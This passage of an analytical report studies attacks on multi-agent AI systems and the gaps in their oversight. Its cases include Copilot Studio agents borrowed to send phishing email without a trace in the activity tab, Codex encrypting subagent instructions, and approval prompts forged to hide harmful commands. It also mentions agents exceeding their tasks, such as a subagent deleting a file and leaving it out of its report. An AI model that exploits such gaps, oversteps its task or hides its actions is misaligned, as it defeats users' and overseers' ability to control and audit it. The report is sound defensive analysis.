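A list of permitted domains works even if the model is completely fooled, and the system's owner could detect the attack from a log of blocked requests when the answer shown to the user looks normal. However, an attacker may be able to route data through a permitted site. In a system of several agents, the list would also have to include any outside agent that the assistant is supposed to consult, so it would not have stopped Unit 42's financial assistant from sending its user's chat history to the research assistant.

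## When owners and developers cannot read the messages either: Copilot Studio and Codex

When a final answer hides an injected action, an investigator has to find it in the system's records. Unit 42 could explain its demonstrations because the financial assistant's log contained every exchange with the research assistant. Two widely used products have recorded less. In Microsoft's Copilot Studio, when one agent called another, the owner of the called agent saw no messages in its activity tab. In OpenAI's Codex, a developer can see that one agent gave another a task but can't read the task. Both gaps remove evidence that an investigator would want after an attack.

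### Agents that other agents can borrow

Companies use Copilot Studio to build their own agents. At its 2025 Build conference, Microsoft introduced Connected Agents, a feature that lets one of these agents call another. *Connected Agents*, a report by researchers at the security company Zenity Labs, compares this to reusing a function in a program. A developer who has carefully set up an agent to send official emails can let other agents use it, so nobody has to build the email tool again.

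When the setting is on, an agent shares its knowledge, tools or topics (prepared parts of a conversation) with every other agent in the same environment, the workspace where a company keeps its agents. Zenity Labs found that Copilot Studio turned the setting on by default for every new agent. Owners who never checked it were therefore sharing their agents without choosing to.

To make the connection in Copilot Studio, a person opens their own agent, chooses to add another and picks it from a list. They can also rewrite the added agent's description, which their own agent's model relies on to decide when to call it. In A2A, by contrast, an agent's owner writes the card that describes it.

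Zenity Labs is not entirely clear about who could connect. It says that all other agents in the environment can call an agent that has the setting on, which suggests that anyone who builds agents there could connect one. But it also says that people with "Editor" permission on an agent, which an owner has to grant, can connect their own agent to it "by design". The attack it describes assumes only that the attacker has access to the environment, as an employee who is about to leave might. In either case, Copilot Studio gave the owner no list of the agents that had connected.

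### Emails from the support address

In Zenity Labs' demonstration, the owner builds a customer support agent and gives it a tool for sending email. The tool sends from the owner's mailbox, not the user's, so that customers get answers from the support address. The owner publishes the agent and leaves it open to reuse.

The attacker builds a second agent, adds the support agent to it, and has the support agent call the email tool. The emails come from the company's real address and could contain phishing links or false statements. The attacker could also send so many that other companies start blocking the domain.

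The support agent sends emails on request, so the attacker's agent only had to send it a request, without any planted text. This is a borderline case of agent-to-agent injection because the person behind the request had no authority to make it, but the platform allowed that person's agent to call the support agent. The support agent was a confused deputy, like Unit 42's financial assistant.

The attacker could also publish the second agent in a chat that requires no login, which would let anybody on the internet send email in the company's name. Zenity Labs advises owners to assume that any agent with the setting on is open to anonymous visitors. That is sensible for planning, but it overstates what the setting does, because somebody with access to the environment must first build and publish the agent that lets visitors in.

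### An empty activity tab

Zenity Labs also had a publicly accessible agent call a second agent, named Important Sales Assistant, and checked the activity records of both. The public agent's activity log showed the call, but the sales assistant's activity tab showed no messages, even though the sales assistant did the work.

Suppose a customer forwards a phishing email that came from the support address. The owner would naturally look in the support agent's activity tab, and would find no conversation that could have produced the email. They might reasonably conclude that somebody had broken into the mailbox, and investigate that while the attacker's agent stayed connected.

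The owner therefore could not tell from the tab that a call had taken place, when it had happened, which agent had made it or what the message said. The calling agent's log recorded the call, but the owner would have had to know which agent to check, and in the demonstration that agent belonged to the attacker. An administrator with access to every agent in the environment might have found the call by searching the agents' logs one at a time.

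Underhill (2025), in *Copilot Studio Feature Enables Silent AI Backdoors*, reported that standard monitoring and audit mechanisms fail to capture the abuse. Zenity Labs' evidence doesn't establish this. Zenity compared two activity logs, one of which recorded the call, and doesn't report searching the audit log that Microsoft keeps for a whole company. Zenity also sells a product that displays both sides of such calls, which its report promotes, but anyone with two agents can easily check the finding.

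### What Microsoft has documented since

Neither Zenity Labs' report nor Underhill's article includes a reply from Microsoft. In May 2026, Microsoft's documentation for the activity page, *Review agent activity*, did not mention connected agents, so it doesn't show whether calls from other agents now appear on that page.

According to the documentation, the page lists each activity with the user's name (or "Automated" if no person was involved), channel, date, number of completed steps and status. Opening an activity shows a transcript and a map of what the agent did. However, people see only their own interactions with the agent and those in which it used their credentials.

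By this rule, the owner in the email demonstration should have seen the activity, because the tool used the owner's mailbox. But the rule would hide a colleague's use of the support agent if another agent used only its knowledge, for instance to get answers from internal documents, without the owner's credentials. This would be true even if Microsoft had fixed the gap that Zenity Labs found. The rule probably doesn't explain the empty tab in Zenity Labs' test, because Zenity's own product showed the same actor for both agents, which suggests that the tester was looking for their own interaction.

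The activity page can also show a "rationale" for a tool call. A model writes this explanation when someone asks for it, based on the agent's activity and metadata, and Microsoft warns that it might be inaccurate. It could help an investigator decide where to look, but it isn't a record of what another agent requested.

Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) concerns a different record, the company-wide log of administrative changes. In August and September 2025, this log missed four kinds of change to an agent:

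- changes to its authentication, including removing the need to log in;
- changes to the settings that record its conversations;
- sharing it with other people in the company;
- publishing a new version.

An attacker with Editor permission could have removed the login, turned off conversation recording, published the altered agent and then questioned it anonymously. The company would have had no record of the changes or the conversation.

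Microsoft rated the problem "Important", and in October Datadog confirmed that the log recorded all four changes. In November, changes to authentication and to conversation recording were missing from the log again, and later they appeared only some of the time. On 2 March 2026, Microsoft told Datadog that its engineers could not reproduce this.

The missing records of sharing matter most for Connected Agents, because Editor permission is one way to make a connection. For a connection made in September 2025, an investigator might have found no record of the call in the agent's activity or of its owner giving a colleague access. But the log did record the creation of new agents during Datadog's test, so a security team could have looked for an unfamiliar agent created shortly before the emails.

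Zenity Labs recommends switching the setting off before publishing an agent, particularly if the agent has access to business data. It also recommends never running sensitive tools with the owner's credentials. With that change, the departing employee could have sent emails only from their own account. Both measures prevent misuse, but the activity tab remains incomplete, so an owner who wants to share an agent still needs another record of who uses it.

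### How Codex came to hide delegated tasks

Codex consists of an open-source program on the developer's machine and models on OpenAI's servers. The program keeps a log of each session. Until June 2026, the log recorded in plain text any task that the main agent gave a subagent. *Codex Is Still Open Source* (2026) gives an example in which the main agent asks a subagent to review changes to a login system and report any regressions, meaning things that used to work and no longer do. The log now shows such a task only as ciphertext, an encrypted string that the developer can't read.

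*Regression*, an issue that the developer ignatremizov posted in the public repository, traces this change to pull request 26210, "Encrypt multi-agent v2 message payloads", which OpenAI merged on 5 June. The pull request covers three actions in MultiAgentV2, the newer of two systems that Codex uses to run subagents. `spawn_agent` creates a subagent and gives it a task, `send_message` sends a message to an existing agent, and `followup_task` gives an existing agent more work.

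The instruction now travels as follows:

1. The main agent's model writes the instruction on OpenAI's servers.
2. The servers encrypt it and send the ciphertext to the Codex program on the developer's machine.
3. The program stores the ciphertext in its log and leaves the field for readable text empty.
4. When the program starts the subagent, it sends the same ciphertext back to OpenAI.
5. The servers decrypt it and put the plain instruction into the subagent's context.

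The program cannot recover the readable text, so the developer can't get it back by changing how the log is displayed. OpenAI also removed the preview of encrypted tasks from the program. According to Vaughan's *Encrypted Subagent Delegation*, a post on a personal blog about Codex, pull request 33030 then removed the task text from the list of running agents on 14 July.

A developer can still see when the main agent created a subagent, which tools and commands the subagent used, what those commands returned, what code it changed and what result it reported. The models' hidden reasoning and the compressed history that replaces a long context were already unreadable. *Codex Is Still Open Source* distinguishes this material from delegation, because reasoning shows how a model reached its own decision, whereas a delegated task makes another agent act. The distinction is a good one, because a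 delegated task is more like a tool call, and Codex leaves its other tool calls readable.

### Which models encrypt, and whether they still do

The encryption first shipped in version 0.138.0 of Codex on 8 June. According to *The Multi-Agent Auditability Gap* (Vaughan, 2026), developers using GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.6 Terra could not avoid it once version 0.144.4 made MultiAgentV2 the default on 14 July. GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest of the three models, stayed on the older system with readable instructions.

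The accounts differ on whether GPT-5.5 encrypts instructions between agents. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Codex now encrypts instructions between AI agents* reports that for a while the model did so even when the developer had switched the feature off, and that OpenAI has apparently since returned it to readable instructions. Vaughan cites that article but still lists GPT-5.5 as encrypted. The Decoder is more likely to be right about mid-July because it describes both the problem and its reversal.

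It is harder to establish whether Codex still does this in December 2026. On 27 July, Vaughan (2026) described the encryption as an active regression, and ignatremizov's issue was still open without an official response. More recent evidence comes from OpenAI's documentation of the multi-agent feature in its API, through which Codex also sends and receives its encrypted instructions. On 22 November, the documentation still showed messages between agents as encrypted for models from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6.2, and it mentioned no exception for Luna. Codex therefore very probably still does this, though OpenAI could have added a readable copy to Codex's log without changing the API.

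The documentation also shows that some of the fields around an encrypted message are in plain text: the type of action, the names of the sender and recipient, the name of the task, and a setting called `fork_turns`, which controls how much of the parent's context the subagent receives. A developer could use these fields to draw a complete diagram of which agent wrote to which, but couldn't see what they wrote. Messages from a subagent back to its parent are encrypted too, although the sample code can still print the text that a subagent produces as output. Developers can't use summaries of the models' reasoning instead, because the API doesn't offer them when the multi-agent feature is on.

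### Possible reasons for the encryption

OpenAI gave no reason in the pull request, and its API documentation doesn't give one either. Everything published about its motives is conjecture.

The most common guess is that OpenAI wants to prevent distillation, the training of one model on another's output. A strong model's instructions to its subagents show how it divides a difficult job, so they would be useful to a competitor. The Decoder considers this explanation plausible and mentions suspicions that the Chinese company Zhipu AI had distilled its GLM-5.2 model from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

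The Decoder finds privacy just as plausible. OpenAI's API already encrypts some intermediate material and has the developer's program hold it between requests, so OpenAI doesn't have to store it in readable form. But this doesn't explain why the developer can't have a readable copy. The Codex program already keeps the user's request on the machine in plain text and could do the same with a delegated task.

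*Codex Is Still Open Source* also mentions message integrity. If the encryption detects changes, it would prevent malicious software on the developer's machine from rewriting a task on its way to the subagent, as the attacker in He and colleagues' paper did with messages between agents. That protection would be useful, but a signature could provide it and leave the text readable.

Distillation is the only one of these explanations that requires hiding the text from the developer, so it fits best, but that fit isn't evidence of what OpenAI intended.

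### What developers asked for

Developers complain mainly about debugging. When a subagent makes a mistake, they want to know whether the main agent gave it the wrong task. *L'outil CLI de Codex d'OpenAI chiffre désormais les instructions échangées*, an article on a French site for programmers, reports that the developer who opened the issue compared this to building Skynet, the hostile AI in the *Terminator* films, and being unable to audit it. Another developer called the lack of transparency catastrophic. Some stopped using subagents or moved to other open-source tools.

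According to The Decoder, several developers also found that handing over a task sometimes failed because OpenAI's servers could not decrypt it, even when both agents used the same model.

The issue proposes keeping the encrypted message for delivery and storing a readable copy beside it in the log. Vaughan writes that a modified version of Codex already works this way. However, if OpenAI encrypts the messages to prevent distillation, a readable copy would defeat that purpose.

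The readable copy's value for investigating injections would also depend on how Codex produced it. If OpenAI's servers made it from the same text that they encrypt, it would be good evidence of what the subagent received. But if the main agent's model had to write the message and the copy separately, a model that had followed an injected instruction could put something harmless in the copy.

Vaughan suggests several ways around the encryption. A developer can use Luna, which is less capable, or run separate Codex sessions and pass the task between them in a file, which leaves a readable record. A hook, a script that runs before each tool call, could also save the task. Vaughan warns that the hook might receive only ciphertext, and it probably would, since the task is already encrypted when it reaches the developer's machine.

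Business customers may also be able to read these messages through OpenAI's Compliance Platform, but Vaughan notes that OpenAI hasn't disclosed whether the platform keeps readable copies. Such copies would matter especially to companies legally required to keep logs.

### A deleted file with a readable record

In a hypothetical example, a developer asks Codex to update a project's installation guide. The main agent reads the guide and the web page of a third-party library the project uses. It then delegates the writing to a subagent, which updates the guide and deletes `settings-backup.json`, a file the developer wanted to keep. The final answer mentions the guide but not the deletion.

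The next day the developer notices that the file is missing and opens the log. The command that deleted it is easy to find among the subagent's tool calls, but the developer also wants to know why the subagent ran it. The main agent may have delegated the task badly, the subagent may have carried it out badly, or an injected instruction may have come in through either agent.

| Explanation | The task given to the subagent | Planted text about the file |
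|---|---|---|
| Bad delegation: the main agent wrongly thought the file was obsolete | Includes deleting the file | None |
| Bad execution: the subagent went beyond its task | Only updating the guide | None |
| Injection through the main agent | Includes deleting the file | On the library's page, which the main agent read |
| Injection through the subagent | Only updating the guide | In something the subagent read |

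If the record is readable, the developer can start with the task the main agent gave the subagent. If the task includes deleting the file, the main agent had already asked for the deletion when the subagent started, and the developer should check what the main agent had read. A hidden request on the library's page to remove backup files would point strongly to an injection, especially if the task repeated its wording. If nothing the main agent read mentioned the file, a bad delegation is more likely.

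If the task mentions only the guide, the developer can check what the subagent read before it deleted the file. Finding an instruction to delete backups would again suggest an injection, while finding none would suggest that the subagent made a mistake.

Even with this record, the developer can't confirm that the planted text changed the main agent's decision, because the main agent's reasoning is encrypted. The task might also be vague. If the main agent told the subagent to update the guide and tidy up anything outdated, both agents are partly responsible for the deletion.

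### The same file with an encrypted record

When the record is encrypted, the developer can't read the middle column of the table. If there is no planted text to find, the developer can't tell from the log whether the main agent delegated badly or the subagent carried out the task badly. In both cases, the log shows that the main agent created a subagent and sent it ciphertext, and that the subagent deleted a file. The developer would fix the first fault by telling the main agent more clearly what it may delegate, and the second by giving the subagent less freedom to delete things. Without the task, the developer has to guess which fix is needed or make both.

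Planted text on the library's page would still be visible, because Codex leaves the results of tool calls readable. The developer could reasonably suspect an injection but could not see whether the planted request had passed from the page into the subagent's task. The main agent might have ignored the request, and the subagent might have deleted the file by mistake. If the main agent had also passed its own context to the subagent, both agents would have had the page in their context, and the developer could not tell from the log which one had obeyed the request.

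An injection through the subagent is easier to trace because the planted text appears in the results of the subagent's own tool calls, followed by the deletion. The two subagents in the previous section that deleted the same file had both fetched the poisoned page themselves. In Codex, the encryption would have hidden their assignments, but the page and both deletions would still have been readable.

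The developer has few other ways to find out what the task was. Running the job again might produce a different task, and an attacker could have changed the web page in the meantime. If the developer asked the main agent what it had requested, the agent would write a new explanation, which could be wrong for the same reasons as Microsoft's "rationale". Only OpenAI could give a definite answer, because its servers can decrypt the task.

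Encryption also limits what the developer can do to prevent damage. Some of the defences in earlier sections inspect or trim the messages between agents, which a program on the developer's machine can't do if they are encrypted. OpenAI could run such checks on its servers, but the developer would have to rely on it to do so.

However, the Codex program receives the deletion command in plain text before running it. A rule requiring the developer's approval for every deletion could have saved the file in all four cases, if the developer had noticed what they were approving.

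## What users are asked to approve, and what their approval covers

Even when a user reads an approval request carefully, the agent may treat their "yes" as covering more than they had in mind. Someone who uses an agent can consent to three different things:

- a task, such as finding news about the AI market;
- a particular action, such as buying ten shares;
- a disclosure, in which the agent gives some of the person's data to a particular recipient, such as another company's agent.

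In Unit 42's demonstrations, a user who asked for market news ended up with ten unwanted shares in one case and a leaked chat history in the other. By asking for news, the user agreed to the steps that finding news normally takes, including a question to a research service. Those steps don't include buying shares or telling the research service what the user owns. Agreeing to one of these would not cover the other, so a user who shared their holdings to get a more relevant briefing would still not have authorised a trade.

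Users sometimes want a say in an action even when it is part of the task they requested. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to book an airport ride but may want it to check with them before it spends money.

### Permission to see data and permission to send it

An assistant often has to read a user's data to be useful, and once the data is in its context, the model can copy it into any message. Ordinary permissions determine whether an agent may call a tool, but not which of the user's details it may include in the call.

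Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Claws in Plain Sight*, tested what models do with this freedom. They gave five configurations of DeepSeek and Claude models an invented customer's age, gender, income bracket and occupation, and asked for a tool call that would prepare a product offer. A memo in the prompt claimed that the call had to include these details. In 90 of the 120 runs, a policy in the same prompt restricted the use of the details, and the models broke it in 40 of those 90. Under the strictest policy, models disclosed details in 8 of 30 runs, and all 8 were runs with Claude models.

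The researchers ran each combination once and didn't send the data anywhere, so these figures can't show how often real assistants leak. But like the hotel agent's request for Maria's passport number, the memo made unnecessary data look like a requirement of a legitimate job. Dong and colleagues propose a program that checks every field against the purpose and the recipient before a call goes out. The program could let the hotel receive Maria's name and dates but hold back her passport number until she agreed to send it.

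### People who approve everything themselves

Yan had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven actions were necessary for the assigned tasks, and the other seven went beyond what the tasks required, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget.

One group of 34 people had to allow or deny every action. They approved the seven extra actions 40% of the time. Twelve let the assistant read the bank transactions, and 30 let it phone the airport, which nobody had asked it to do.

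A second group set rules in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and approved 67% of the extra actions they were asked about. For a third group, a model handled the routine actions and referred the doubtful ones to the user. It correctly referred all seven extra actions, and the users approved them 46% of the time.

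Some of these approvals may have been genuine consent. A person who accepts travel insurance for $12 has agreed to buy it, even if the original task didn't mention it. The money was also imaginary, and Yan recruited some of the second group separately after the random assignment, which weakens the comparison between groups. Still, an agent can evidently use an approval prompt to ask to extend its task, even though the prompt also lets the user stop it.

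### Prompts that describe a different action

Yan's participants at least read accurate descriptions. In a real product, the agent's model may write some of the text in the approval prompt, so an attacker who has misled the model can influence what the user reads. A financial assistant might ask, "Complete the last step of your market briefing?" when the action awaiting approval is an order for shares.

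Checkmarx's *Turning AI Safeguards Into Weapons with HITL Dialog Forging* describes an attack of this kind, called Lies-in-the-Loop. (HITL stands for "human in the loop".) Checkmarx, a company that sells software security, demonstrated it on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent:

1. The attacker plants instructions in something the agent will read.
2. The agent proposes a command in which a harmful part is surrounded by a lot of harmless-looking text.
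3. The approval prompt is so long that the harmful part is off the screen. The attacker can also influence the one-line summary of the command.
4. The user approves what they can see, and the program runs the whole command.

Checkmarx found a related weakness in Microsoft's Copilot Chat, which displayed formatting codes inside a command as if they were part of the interface. This happened only after the user had answered the prompt, so it could not have affected their decision. Checkmarx expects some other product to do the same before the user answers.

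Neither vendor accepted that it had a vulnerability to fix. Anthropic classed Checkmarx's reports from August 2025 as "Informative" and outside its threat model, the list of attacks it tries to defend against. Microsoft closed its case in November 2025, saying that the behaviour required several unusual actions by the user, did not occur reliably and came with warnings. It still passed the report to its engineers. Checkmarx doesn't report testing how many users would be fooled.

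An approval prompt can mislead even when the model hasn't written any of it. In July 2026, Wiz's *GhostApproval* reported a flaw in how six coding assistants handle links, which are files that point to other files elsewhere on the machine. Claude Code, Cursor and Google's Antigravity asked the user to approve a change to a harmless-looking link, then changed the file it pointed to. Amazon Q Developer and Windsurf changed the file before the user could refuse, and Augment didn't ask at all.

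In Claude Code, the model's reasoning had identified the real file, but the approval prompt didn't mention it. Amazon, Google and Cursor fixed the flaw. Anthropic initially replied that the user had chosen to trust the folder and had approved the edit, which is a weak defence if the prompt named the wrong file. Anthropic later told Wiz that it had added a warning in version 2.1.32, nine days before Wiz's report. Wiz apparently found the problem in the later version 2.1.42 and doesn't explain the discrepancy.

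### What a confirmation has to show

Unit 42 recommended out-of-band confirmation. For this, the program holds the call, builds the approval request from the call itself and shows it where the model can't alter it, such as in a banking app. Because of the flaw that Wiz found, the program also has to work out what a name refers to before displaying it.

For Unit 42's two attacks, the confirmation might contain the following:

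| Part of the confirmation | Share purchase | Data leak |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Buy shares | Send personal data to an outside agent |
| Exact values | The company, ten shares and the highest price | The full text of the message, including the chat history |
| Account or recipient | The user's brokerage account | The research service and the company that runs it |
| What came just before | A message from the research service | A message from the research service |

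The approval should cover only the values shown to the user. If the agent changes ten shares to a hundred, the program should ask again. The user's answer also has to arrive by a route that agents can't use, or an agent could fabricate it, as the agents on Google's repository could have fabricated a review.

Users can't always tell from exact values what will happen. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems, and in 31 of them the user could not judge the action from the prompt. For example, a short command that runs a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises everything in the script. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in current products show a bare command on a single line, and some refer only to "this action".

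Users also can't learn from a confirmation whether a value is true. The travel assistant picked up a false booking address from a guest review. An out-of-band prompt would have accurately shown Maria the attacker's address, and she would probably have approved it because she had no reason to know the hotel's real one.

### Approval fatigue

OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* advises developers to let users confirm every MCP tool operation, including operations that only read data. An agent that makes hundreds of MCP calls would then ask the user for approval hundreds of times.

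Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97% in August. Most of the commands were probably safe, so these rates don't prove that users were careless.

Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence. Partway through a coding session, the program replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. The share was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer at work. Anthropic also published the result to justify replacing most of these prompts.

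Developers describe themselves as more attentive to permission requests. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered questions about permissions. Of those who answered, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that stopping to click every ten seconds defeated the point of being faster.

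Many users turn approval prompts off. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips them. Users had enabled automatic approval in 80 of the 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*.

Users seem to pay more attention when Claude Code shows them a plan for the whole job. They reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They may reject a plan because they want a better one, not because they are thinking about security, but they do seem to read it. However, approving a plan can't cover an instruction that another agent sends after the work has started. The user who wanted market news could have approved a sensible plan before the research assistant sent its first message.

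### What automatic reviewers catch and miss

Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans have used auto mode by default, and in October Anthropic announced it would extend this to most of its Claude apps. In auto mode, a second model, called a classifier, reviews actions that could do damage and blocks those it rates as too risky. OpenAI (2026) describes a similar option for Codex, in which a reviewing agent can approve low-risk requests, or high-risk ones that the user has sufficiently authorised.

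According to Anthropic, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The program withholds the agent's explanations because they could lead the classifier to approve something it should block, and it withholds the results of tool calls because they may contain injected text. In a test on 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff, the system wrongly blocked 0.4%.

The table shows how often it let dangerous actions through. The first two tests used an earlier version.

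| Test | Dangerous actions | Share that got through |
|---|---|---|
| Real cases in which Claude went beyond its instructions | 52 | 17% |
| Artificial attempts to send data out | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| The commands shown to the paid testers | 1,053 | 11% |
| Attacks by the safety company Apollo Research, after improvements | Not given | 7% |

The 17% comes from only 52 cases, but those were real mistakes. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but misjudged what the user had consented to. For example, a request to tidy up a proposed code change doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. An automatic reviewer therefore makes the same kind of error as an agent that treats consent to a task as consent to anything related to it. It approves actions by predicting what the user would accept, and the user may never learn that it did so.

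Subagents complicate approval because the orchestrator's instruction replaces the user's message in their context. A classifier that saw only that context would treat the instruction as the user's authorisation. Anthropic's system therefore checks the task when the orchestrator delegates it, while it can still compare the task with what the user wrote. It also checks the subagent's actions before the results go back to the orchestrator, but if it finds a problem then, it only adds a warning.

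Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test 72 indirect prompt injections, ten times each. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded, on average, against Anthropic's latest models without a reviewer, so the result is mostly due to the models themselves. The effect of a reviewer is clearer for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, where the attacks' success rate fell from 19.03% with full access to 5.83% with automatic review. The attacks had been optimised against an older Claude model, and OpenAI had updated its reviewer by the time Anthropic published the results.

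An automatic reviewer should catch the share purchase more easily than the data leak, as should the context grounding that Unit 42 recommended. People are a poor backup for what it misses. In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier let 116 dangerous commands through, and the testers had stopped only 6 of those. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes themselves, which is sensible if users can tell which changes are high-stakes.

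### What activity displays show, and who reads them

A user who no longer approves each action could still look at a record of what the agent did. Microsoft 365 Copilot offers such a record, going back 30 days, as a preview feature. For each task, it can show what the user asked for, which tools or actions the agent used, what the agent produced and whether the agent is waiting for an answer. The level of detail depends on the type of agent, and Microsoft's description doesn't mention messages between agents.

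OpenAI lets a business customer's security team export logs of Codex users' prompts, approval decisions, tool results and blocked network connections. At OpenAI, another AI agent reads such logs first and passes its analysis to the security staff.

More information doesn't necessarily help people find mistakes. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 participants, using an agent that operates a web browser. The first study used the agent's normal display, which lists every step. Participants had the agent calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In another task, a participant read in the log that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart and believed it, though the cart contained two.

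The researchers then designed a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it, but their accuracy hardly improved, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. Participants often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable. A display that summarises an attack as "consulted research service" could reassure users in the same way.

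In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent. They readily noticed faulty code when a check visibly failed, but when the agent introduced a defect that no check revealed, they often missed it and remained confident. When a prompt injection succeeds covertly, nothing visibly fails either, although these participants were looking for bugs and not for signs of an attack.

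Supervision can still help when the problem is on the screen. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) tested web pages designed to manipulate people, for example with misleading default settings. In 14 of 16 tasks, participants were less likely to fall for these designs when supervising an agent. They also had to divide their attention between the agent's written plan and its actions in the browser.

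There are good reasons to hide some detail. Listing every step overwhelms people, as participants in the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues complained. Privacy is another reason, since an agent's messages may contain personal data about the user or somebody else. Microsoft shows users only their own activity and keeps the detailed timelines from administrators. An outside company may have trade secrets to protect. A hotel, for instance, might not want customers to see its agent's pricing rules.

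None of these reasons justifies hiding a purchase from the user, or a disclosure of the user's own data. A short display, compiled from the program's record of tool calls, could list what the agent bought, changed or deleted and what it sent to whom, with the rest available on request. One of the developers interviewed by Salerno and colleagues said that you can't really see what subagents are doing or what instructions they are using. The display would help show what subagents did, but not what instructions they used.

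### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act's rules on human oversight and logging apply to systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI for certain listed uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and border control, and AI that serves as a safety component in some regulated products. An assistant that books hotels, summarises market news or writes ordinary software would not normally be high-risk.

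Article 14 requires the developer of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces. A prompt that people approve out of habit would be poor evidence of effective oversight.

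Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically. Its developer and the organisation that uses it must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months. The Act doesn't say whether messages between agents must be readable in those logs. If a hiring system delegated work through encrypted messages, as Codex does, its log might record every delivery without revealing any of the instructions. Whether such a log would satisfy the Act is an open question.

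These duties were due to apply to the listed uses from August 2026. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 moved the dates for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The earlier date is for the listed uses and the later for AI in regulated products.

For most other assistants that deal with people directly, the Act mainly requires that users know they are dealing with an AI. Maria's assistant could meet this requirement without telling her that it had consulted another company's agent.

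### When the agents belong to two organisations

The AI Act assigns duties for each system separately, so the travel company would be responsible for its assistant and the hotel for its agent. Article 25 requires a written agreement between the developer of a high-risk system and the suppliers of the tools and services it uses. This requirement might cover an outside agent that such a system uses regularly, but it wouldn't help Maria, because her assistant isn't high-risk.

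The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, is clearer about her passport number. The travel company decides how its assistant uses her data, so it needs a legal basis for sending the number to the hotel, and it may send only what the booking requires. The hotel needs its own legal basis for collecting the number. The travel company probably couldn't defend the disclosure just by saying that the hotel's agent had asked for it.

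Neither law settles who should bear the loss on the ten unwanted shares. That would depend on the user's contracts with the broker and the assistant's provider, and on national rules about when one party can act for another. Those rules developed around people and companies, and are harder to apply to a program that had the user's authority but followed instructions from someone else's program.

The AI Act also doesn't specify whether consent to a task covers instructions that another company's agent adds along the way, and it doesn't require the two companies to keep matching records. A user who disputed the purchase could use the financial assistant's log to show that the order followed an outside message, but not who was behind that message.
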